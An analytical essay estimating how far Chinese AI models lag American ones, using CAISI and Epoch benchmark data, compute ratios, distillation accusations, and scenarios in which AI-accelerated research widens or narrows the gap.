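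Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable stand-in for the Chinese lag, but four months is probably too short. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which models usually take almost seven months to gain. According to Epoch, 8 points is also about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart. Four months would be right only if American models had improved much faster than usual in early 2026.

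### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight months

The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and considered it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) published the results on 1 May.

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, it estimates how difficult each question is and how able each model is:

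chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's ability scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. To estimate the lag in months, CAISI fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models in all. V4 matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

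On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 scored level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of only two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three maths competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
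| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

Eight months is a better estimate of the US lead than two. V4 does as well as Opus 4.6 in maths and science but much worse on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report left out. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. PortBench is private and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are nearly private, so it is hard for a laboratory to train on them, even by accident.

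CAISI's estimate of the lag depends on how it weights its tests. Each of five fields counts equally, so the one cybersecurity test counts as much as the three maths competitions combined, and CAISI had to estimate V4's cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls, and a long lag makes those controls look effective. But CAISI published its formula and scores, so others can check them for bias.

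Liang spoke to his investors less than three weeks later, and he put China further behind than the US government had put his own model. He may have been thinking of unreleased American models. If American companies typically use a model for four months before releasing it, adding those months to CAISI's eight gives 12, the first figure Liang mentioned.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot released K3 on 17 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, and that K3 might have eliminated that lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline, and reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

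K3 was released roughly a couple of weeks after Claude Fable 5. That gap is K3's lag only on the tests where it matched Fable 5, which it did on some. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631 in a ranking where people compare models' web page designs. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. K3 came a close second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

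On Artificial Analysis's broader index, however, K3 was about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was already out when CAISI published its report on 1 May, so K3's lag on this index was at least two and a half months. But on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, K3 solved about 39% while some American models solved almost 90%, according to Epoch data cited by The Decoder. When CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3 at breaking into software, it beat Zhipu's GLM-5.2 but was a long way behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

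The blogger thezvi adds in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. If that score holds up, K3 was about as far behind US models as Chinese models usually are, and it looked better because it was strongest in popular rankings. The best estimate of K3's lag is probably three to seven months.

Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, presumably per token, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost more to run on the office tasks and took nearly an hour on each one. A Chinese model can match an American one by running for longer, but this takes more compute.

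### Compute ratios for countries, companies and models

In December 2026, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, put the American advantage in compute at about 10 to 1 between the five largest developers on each side and about 8 to 1 between the two countries. Of the Chinese developers, ByteDance came closest to the American ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national advantage at about 9 to 1, while Luo's shares imply 5 to 1.

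The Institute's two ratios differ because Chinese compute is more spread out than American compute. If the five largest American developers have 60% of US compute, the two ratios imply that the five largest Chinese developers have 48% of China's. This fits Liang's complaint that China has too many companies building large models.

A single Chinese laboratory can be much worse off than either ratio suggests. Suppose the five American developers have 100 units of compute each and the Chinese five have 50 between them. If ByteDance has 22 of those and the other four split the rest equally, they have 7 each, and each American developer has about 14 times as much compute as any of those four. The gap is wider still for smaller laboratories.

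Epoch also estimates how much computation was used to train individual models, though it calls several of these estimates speculative. The table shows them alongside the other figures.

| What is compared | American compute per unit of Chinese compute | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries | 8 | Institute for Progress |
| The two countries | 9 | Parrack |
| Five largest developers on each side | 10 | Institute for Progress |
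| Training of GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Training of GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | Epoch AI |
| Training of xAI's Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 119 | Epoch AI |
| The US and "ours" | 10–100 | Lin |
| The US and "we" | 20 | Liang |

Lin Junyang's lower figure of 10 matches the ratio for the largest developers. His upper figure of 100 is far too high as a ratio between the two countries, but is believable for a small laboratory or a pair of models. Liang's 20 is also more than double the national ratio, so it makes more sense as a comparison between laboratories or training runs. Both men ran laboratories, so it would be natural for them to think in those terms.

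Spending figures make Lin's range look high for Alibaba. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025. Per year, Microsoft's spending is about 4.5 times Alibaba's. Its lead in computing power bought would be about 9 to 1 if Alibaba had to pay twice as much for the same computing power, which is plausible given what Chinese buyers pay for restricted chips.

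The national ratio would be much worse for China if it counted only Chinese-made chips. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei to produce about 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the US in 2026. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch write that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. Estimates of 8 or 9 to 1 therefore depend heavily on how many Nvidia chips China has bought or smuggled, and on whether chips rented in Malaysia count toward China's total.

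### Why a tenfold shortage has cost only months

The formula used earlier for Liang's targets gives a lag of 20 months for a laboratory with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods. An actual lag of eight months means that Chinese laboratories have about a quarter of the compute they would need, by this formula, to be that close.

Part of the explanation is that the chip shortage is smaller for a single training run than it is overall. A Chinese laboratory can use most of its chips to train one model for a few months, while its American rival also needs chips to serve more users and run more experiments. Qwen3-Max used about a quarter of GPT-5's training compute, rather than a tenth.

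More compute doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch estimates that xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The two models came out a month apart, and GPT-5 scored higher. An American company with a similar compute advantage over a Chinese company could also fail to produce the better model.

Chinese laboratories prefer to credit better methods. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters that a new training method let K3 learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it would otherwise have learned from 40 trillion. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that changes to the model's structure also made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If these gains are separate, they multiply to a fivefold improvement over K2, which was a year old. Dario Amodei guessed that training costs fall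 fourfold a year for everyone. By that estimate, Moonshot needed most of its fivefold gain just to keep up.

Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, thinks Chinese laboratories did find something the Americans lacked. He told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that they had cut the complexity of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, by a factor of ten. The model's total calculation falls by less, because attention is only part of it. If attention takes half the calculation on a long document, the total falls by 45%, so the same chips can do 1.8 times as much work. The reduction is smaller on short texts.

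Chinese laboratories also benefit from published research, which is free whether it comes from abroad or from each other. For example, a 2017 paper by Google researchers introduced the form of attention used in nearly all large language models.

Imitation probably accounts for more than any of this. Suppose a leading laboratory uses 80 units of compute on experiments and 20 on the final training run. The Shixiang group's estimate suggests that a follower can skip nine in ten of those experiments. It would then use 8 units on experiments and 20 on the run, for a total of 28. That is 3.6 times less than the leader uses, which is nearly all of the missing factor of four. The 80/20 split is an assumption, but skipping experiments would still matter unless the leader used much less compute on them.

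### How much distillation explains

American officials offer a less favorable explanation, that Chinese companies copy American models. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies said Moonshot had copied from 18 American models, including Fable 5, and that the companies had spread their requests across many accounts and services to avoid detection.

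China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", Osmonbekov reports. Moonshot employees had already answered a similar charge in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said the company had used Fable 5 to develop K3. One employee, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled model. Another, Randy Xia, joked that Moonshot must have set a world record, because Fable 5 had come out only 15 days before K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

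Fifteen days seems too short to build a whole model from Fable 5, as Xia argues, but it could be enough for smaller uses, because a laboratory can add examples from another model in the last weeks of training. Axios dates Fable 5 to June rather than 1 July, which would have given Moonshot more time. Moonshot could also have been copying older models for many months.

Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and Claude, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the 20 trillion that Huang Zhenxin mentioned. Copying on this scale would provide far too little data to give a model most of its knowledge.

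Still, 16 million worked examples would cost $320 million if people charged $20 to write each one. Liang considered such examples the key to better agents, so distillation could save a Chinese laboratory a lot of money and time in an area where it was behind.

The agencies also claim that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million. The price of the copied answers can't be the main omission, since even 32 billion tokens would cost only about $480,000 at $15 per million. The agencies' stronger argument is that American companies had paid for the research behind those answers.

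According to CyberScoop, the accusation is that DeepSeek used American models, including Grok 4, to train "R1 and R3". DeepSeek has no well-known model called R3, so this is probably a mistake for V3. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, after both R1 and its May update, so it could have helped only with later models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers complained that there was no evidence for the July accusation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

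K3's uneven results are consistent with distillation, as The Decoder suggests. American models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so there would be less to copy in that field, where K3 is weak. But a laboratory that concentrated its limited compute on coding and office work would get the same pattern without distillation. K3's good score on Artificial Analysis's private test also can't come from memorised answers.

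Distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories some months on agents and coding, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for their success. The most persuasive source on this is Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, which has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. He attacked K3 for undermining the profits of frontier models, but conceded that distillation couldn't explain its performance.

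### Who gains from which number

Everyone who has given an estimate wants something, and often two things that pull in opposite directions.

| Speaker | What the speaker stands to gain | Likely push on the lag | Likely push on the chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Customers for open Chinese models, and shareholders in 2027 | Shorter | Smaller |
| Liang | Investors' money to spend on chips | Either way | Larger |
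| Tang | Confident shareholders, but also state support | Either way | Larger |
| Lin | More compute for research, and modest expectations | Longer | Larger |
| Yao | Recruits for Tencent's AI team | Shorter | Smaller |
| Yan | Patience with M4's weaknesses | Longer | Larger |
| State newspapers | Confidence in Chinese technology | Shorter | Smaller |

Liang's position is the most awkward, because investors won't back a laboratory that can't catch up or pay for more chips for one that already has. The estimate "one to two years behind on a twentieth of the compute" helps him with investors by making DeepSeek sound both talented and short of chips, but it could also be true.

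Complaining about chips is risky for anyone who hopes to influence Washington, because opponents of chip sales can quote the complaint. The Institute for Progress quoted Liang's 2024 remark that the chip bans were the problem when it argued against letting three Chinese firms buy 1.3 million H20s. A Chinese founder who wanted looser controls would do better to say that they made no difference. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which had chips to sell in China, said something similar when he claimed that China was "right behind us".

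American officials have their own reasons to stress distillation. It explains how China kept up without implying that the export controls failed, and it suggests that the problem is temporary. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

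An estimate is worth checking when the person giving it has a motive, but it may still be right. Lee benefits from a low estimate of the lag, and his six to nine months matches both Epoch's and CAISI's estimates. Lin benefited from a high estimate of the compute ratio, and the bottom of his range matches the Institute for Progress's figure for the largest developers. Liang's estimate of the lag differs most from the measurements, but he gave it in private, about models that included his own, and he probably knew more than CAISI did about what DeepSeek couldn't yet do.

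## Whether the gap is expected to compound, stay constant or close

Since 2023, Chinese models have stayed 4 to 14 months behind American ones, although American laboratories have had roughly ten times as much compute. The gap could compound, with the American lead helping American laboratories pull further ahead. It could also stay constant, with Chinese models arriving equally late each time, or it could close. Much depends on whether effective compute grows at the same rate in both countries.

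### A formula for the lag

The earlier check of Liang Wenfeng's targets assumed that the compute needed for a given model falls fourfold a year. A more general formula allows for any rate of growth. It is only an illustration, and none of the Chinese speakers has used it. Suppose a leading laboratory and a follower both multiply their effective compute by g every year, and the follower has a fraction r of the leader's. Then:

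lag in years = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute needs ten times as much to reach the leader's present level. If both increase their compute tenfold a year, that takes a year. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is only two years behind, because its compute grows tenfold each year.

With Liang's figure of a twentieth, the follower lags by about 16 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year and by about 26 months if it grows fourfold. To lag by only six months at tenfold growth, the follower needs about a third of the leader's effective compute.

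The fourfold rate is Dario Amodei's guess for better methods alone. Laboratories also add chips, so the overall rate should be higher. Official figures that Chi and Xu reported in the Global Times imply that China's computing power grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, which would make the overall rate tenfold. Li Guangmi, who moderated the January 2026 summit in Beijing, said that compute alone grows about tenfold a year at every leading model company, according to ChinaTalk's translation. If methods also improved fourfold a year, a laboratory with a twentieth of the compute would be less than ten months behind. Liang's trouble finding chips makes Li's rate hard to believe for Chinese companies, so tenfold growth overall is the safer assumption.

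Tenfold growth also makes it easier to explain why a tenfold shortage of compute has left Chinese laboratories only about eight months behind. They would need to get about twice as much out of each chip as American laboratories do, rather than four times as much.

### When the ratio changes

If the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's stays fixed, so does the lag. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be 12 months behind in both 2026 and 2030, although each would have 10,000 times as much by then. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the overall compute gap probably hasn't changed much over the years, which would explain why Chinese models haven't fallen further behind. This guess is weak because there is little data on what Chinese companies spend on compute.

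If the ratio falls, the lag grows, but slowly. Suppose methods improve fourfold a year everywhere, while American laboratories increase their chips fourfold a year and Chinese laboratories 2.5-fold. A Chinese laboratory that starts with 1/8 of an American laboratory's effective compute is nine months behind. Three years later it has about 1/33 and is 15 months behind.

Epoch AI points out that American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold Chinese companies back. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about later years, which depend on smuggling, rented chips, Chinese chip production and how hard the Chinese government pushes to catch up.

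At tenfold annual growth, a method that doubles what a Chinese lab gets from its chips cuts the lag by about three and a half months, as long as American labs don't adopt it too.

Epoch AI therefore asks which sources of efficiency help the follower more than the leader, and doubts that inventing better methods is one of them. Testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, save more compute in bigger training runs. Epoch AI also estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. This pay gap casts some doubt on Liang's claim that chance decides which Chinese researchers go abroad.

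Copying methods helps the follower more, but it takes time. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a laboratory that understood a new American model on the day it came out might need three months to train its own.

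Followers may also save less on experiments than the Shixiang group thought when it estimated that a follower needs only a tenth of the leader's compute. If followers could skip nine in ten experiments, their final training runs would probably use most of their research compute. But Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

Distillation helps the follower most, because the leader has no better model to copy. Epoch AI guesses that it makes a follower's compute go several times as far, though not ten times. A threefold gain would be worth almost six months at tenfold annual growth. The evidence is patchy and comes partly from small models trained on the outputs of bigger ones. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a maths competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. American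 companies can also withhold their best models, which would leave Chinese laboratories with older ones to copy.

The formula doesn't account for laboratories improving in jumps or dividing their chips differently between customers and research. It also leaves out that more compute doesn't guarantee a better model, as xAI found when Grok 4 scored below GPT-5. For the question of compounding, the most important omission is that a laboratory's growth rate may depend on how good its models already are.

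### How a lead could compound

AI models now help write code, run experiments and analyse results. A laboratory with a better model can therefore improve its methods faster and use them to build an even better one.

This can widen the capability gap even if the lag never changes. Suppose a leader's and a follower's effective compute both grow tenfold a year, and the follower is 12 months behind, so it has a tenth as much. If the leader then builds a model that helps its researchers improve methods 16-fold a year instead of fourfold, its effective compute will grow 40-fold a year.

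The follower builds an equally good model 12 months later and speeds up by the same amount, so it is still 12 months behind. But during those 12 months the leader's effective compute grew 40-fold and the follower's only tenfold, so the leader's advantage has risen from 10 times to 40 times. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points on some test, as in the example based on Amodei's figures, the capability gap has grown from 20 points to 32.

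The lag itself grows only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same level of ability. A shortage of chips for experiments could cause that. Suppose a research project takes the leader eight weeks of human work and two weeks of computing. A follower with a tenth as many chips needs the same eight weeks of human work but 20 weeks of computing. The leader finishes in ten weeks and the follower in 28, so the leader does research 2.8 times as fast.

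Suppose AI makes the human part ten times as fast in both laboratories. The leader finishes in 2.8 weeks and the follower in 20.8, so the leader is more than seven times as fast. The speedup helps the leader far more because the follower spent most of its time waiting for chips. As AI takes over the rest of the human work, the leader's advantage in research speed approaches its tenfold advantage in chips. The AI systems doing this work also need chips to run on, which adds to the follower's disadvantage.

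A follower with few chips can partly work around the shortage by testing ideas on smaller models, as Lin Junyang's team did at Alibaba, and AI may help it choose experiments that are more likely to work. But a laboratory with plenty of chips can also do both.

Epoch AI calls the feedback from using AI in AI research a wildcard. In April 2026 it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, and warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap didn't.

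*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help, as the dominant theory at American laboratories of how to reach AGI. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, is aiming for AI that can build its own successor in 2028. If these expectations are right, whoever starts the process first could pull away quickly, and a lag of eight months could matter a great deal.

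### Liang on AI that speeds up AI research

Liang accepts much of this argument. According to The Low Down's translation, when an investor asked whether AGI would arrive without a sudden jump, he said there was no critical point, but that progress was non-linear because AI can speed up AI research.

In the leaked transcript of the call, Liang describes progress as a staircase, with reasoning as the step for 2025 and agents as the step for 2026. Continual learning comes next, followed by AI that can develop its own next version. He expects that stage, often called a singularity, to be a long and gradual change. Robots come last, when AI can do much of the work of developing them.

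Liang said the first aim of DeepSeek's next model was to help the company's staff build the following one faster. He was now certain that DeepSeek needed AI's help to reach AGI, although the AI still worked alongside people rather than on its own.

Liang doesn't conclude from this that the American lead will compound, though American laboratories have both better models and more chips to run them on. On the same call he set the target of cutting the lag to six months and then three, and ruled out only overtaking the US across the board.

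One reason may be his view of continual learning. He thinks today's agents are limited mainly because they can't keep learning, and that finding a solution takes ideas far more than chips. If so, having better agents doesn't help American labs much with the most important problem.

But even if both countries are equally likely to find the method, the US would probably benefit more. If DeepSeek found it, DeepSeek would publish it, since Liang told the investors that he was willing to show even competitors how to reproduce its work. American laboratories could then use the method with 20 times the compute. If an American laboratory found it first, it could keep the method secret, and Chinese researchers would know only that someone had solved the problem. Knowing that much helped them follow o1 quickly, but it still took months.

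Liang also had less reason to dwell on a compounding gap with investors, who would be unlikely to back a laboratory that was bound to fall further behind. He seems to think there is plenty of time. ChinaTalk points out that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

His targets could come closer if progress accelerated everywhere, a possibility he didn't mention. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, a laboratory with a twentieth of the leader's effective compute would be eight months behind instead of 16. DeepSeek would have halved its lag without coming any closer to the Americans in ability. A laboratory that stayed exactly six months behind during such an acceleration would fall from about a third of the leader's effective compute to a tenth.

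### Self-improvement in Chinese laboratories

The idea that self-improving software will decide the contest is mainly American. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists expect AI to reach human-level intelligence through contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, describes first building a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then giving it hands and feet and training it on the results of its actions. Alibaba chief executive Wu Yongming argues that existing data can't sustain self-improvement because it contains only what people have already expressed.

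This process would be slower than improving software, since a robot can't pick up a cup a million times a second. That would give China time to make more chips, and its factories would be an advantage. Qian suspects that the chip shortage has made such theories more attractive, though they could still be right. American laboratories, which have plenty of chips, also favour the theory that suits them. Unlike many of the Chinese scientists Qian describes, Liang expects AI to learn to improve itself before it gets a body.

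Chinese companies are automating AI research anyway, often without calling it self-improvement. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. The following month it released M2.7, a model that had helped build, monitor and improve its own reinforcement-learning system, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports that MiniMax expects such work to move gradually towards full autonomy. Qian also describes a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days.

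In May, Anthropic said Claude wrote just over 80% of its code, according to SendTech Times' *China’s AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test*. So MiniMax had reached about the same level three months earlier. But the share of code is a poor measure of how much faster research goes, because AI may write the easy 80% while people spend most of their time on the rest.

Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the phone maker Xiaomi, claims a much larger speedup. She told each member of her 100-person team to exchange at least 100 messages a day with an AI agent. In The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*, she says the team now does in three to four weeks what used to take about 40, which is ten to 13 times as fast. She also expects AGI within two years.

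If all of Xiaomi's research had sped up that much, its models should have overtaken everyone else's within months. Luo was probably measuring how many ideas and drafts her team produced rather than how fast its models improved. SendTech Times quotes Xu Weixian, a student researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who similarly warns that AI may find ideas faster without showing that they solve anything important.

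Laboratories short of chips may benefit most from automating work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's core calculations. MiniMax says its M3 model improved a kernel in about 24 hours, which would have taken a team of people up to two weeks. Such work needs few chips and gets more out of the ones a laboratory already has. It could also make it easier to rewrite code for Huawei's Ascend chips. American laboratories can use AI to improve their kernels too, but they don't need to move their code to Ascend, so Chinese laboratories stand to gain more in this area.

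All this makes it less likely that only American laboratories will benefit when AI speeds up research. It fits better with Chinese laboratories speeding up some months later, as in the example where the time lag stays constant while the capability gap grows.

Alvin Graylin, the technology specialist who reported from the Shanghai AI conference, rejects the idea of a permanent American lead. In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), he argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will reproduce whatever the leader builds. He compares this to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years. He is probably right that the methods will spread, but a four-year lead in AI would be longer than any recent estimate of the gap, and a country could do a lot with it.

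Graylin also says the gap has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two or three. At tenfold growth, the leading Chinese laboratory would have gone from about a twelfth of the American leader's effective compute to more than half. That seems unlikely during a chip shortage, and US government tests put the lag at about eight months in spring 2026. A gap of two or three months is more believable for one strong model on tests that suit it.

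No one in ChinaTalk's translation of the January panel argues that self-improving AI will make the American lead permanent. Yao Shunyu thought AI was already improving itself, since Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project, but he called the change gradual. Lin thought progress was linear and only felt exponential because users value even small improvements in programming ability so highly. If he is right, a constant lag would mean a roughly constant capability gap. In May, though, Liang expected progress to become non-linear.

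### Tang Jie's hope for a new paradigm

Tang Jie feared that the gap was widening, but he placed his hopes in a new way of building AI. He told the January panel that a new approach would definitely appear in 2026, perhaps in continual learning, memory or models that combine several senses.

He gave two reasons: universities finally had enough chips to do serious research, and existing methods were becoming inefficient. He said laboratories had gone from about 10 terabytes of training data to 30 and might reach 100, but they could spend one or two billion on the next step and gain very little. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", or how much a model improves for each extra unit of investment. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 points, going from 10 units to 100 takes 90 more units, and going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more for the same gain. A laboratory that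 finds a more efficient method can gain those points without much of the extra compute.

A new method may help a follower most early on, when even a small training run brings large gains. Once everyone has made the easy improvements, the laboratory with more chips can pull ahead again. The history of reasoning models offers some support for this. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 came out less than five months apart, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. R1 was between one and four months behind the American frontier, depending on how one counts. By the time DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026, the lag was about eight months.

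One example can't establish a pattern, and DeepSeek's good timing may partly explain this one. An American company introduced that paradigm too, and Yao thought OpenAI was most likely to introduce the next one. Tang hoped it would be Zhipu but admitted it might not be.

Yao also saw less need for a new paradigm. He thought AI for businesses was improving steadily, with no sign of slowing down, as laboratories trained bigger models and gave them more practice on real tasks. If that continues, laboratories that can't get the chips to train bigger models will be at a disadvantage. China's chances of catching up in the next few years are therefore better if Tang is right that existing methods are running into diminishing returns.

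### What each speaker thinks would change the path

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes the fewest predictions about the gap. In an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in August 2026, Cai says American pressure will lead to a leap in Chinese capability only if China strengthens basic research, frontier technology, industry and its global ecosystem at the same time. Cai also discusses the American AI scholar Gary Marcus, who expects the two countries to come so close that the lead changes hands repeatedly, which none of the six Chinese speakers in the table predicts.

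| Speaker | Expected path | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Perhaps widening | A new paradigm, and more freedom for young researchers to take risks |
| Lin Junyang | A 20% chance that a Chinese company leads in three to five years | More compute for research, and models and chips designed together |
| Liang Wenfeng | Closing to six months and then three, without overtaking across the board | A larger share of American compute, and clever methods |
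| Kai-Fu Lee | Moving up and down around six months, after narrowing from three or four years | American breakthroughs lengthen the lag, and Chinese laboratories learning from them and from each other shorten it |
| Yao Shunyu | A fairly high chance that a Chinese company leads in three to five years | Better lithography and chip software, more business customers and bolder research |
| Cai Cuihong | Narrowing, but it could become entrenched | Whether China builds up its whole AI industry or duplicates projects and settles for poor substitutes |

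Lee, who is usually seen as the optimist, forecasts something closer to a constant lag than a shrinking one. He also expects nearly all the leading companies to reach AGI within six to 12 months of each other, so the gap could not compound much.

American laboratories could also adopt many of the changes in the right-hand column. They can use Tang's new paradigm if it appears, and Google already designs its models and chips together. More chips for China would have a more lasting effect, because they would raise its share of compute without helping American laboratories.

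They are also slow to arrive. Liang expects Chinese chips to stay scarce through 2028, and the period that Lin and Yao were asked about begins in January 2029. If the leading Chinese laboratory still had a tenth of the American leader's effective compute then, its annual growth factor would have to be more than three times the American leader's for it to draw level by January 2031. Even Lin's 20% therefore seems to require something besides chips, such as a method that American laboratories fail to copy or a serious mistake by the leading companies.
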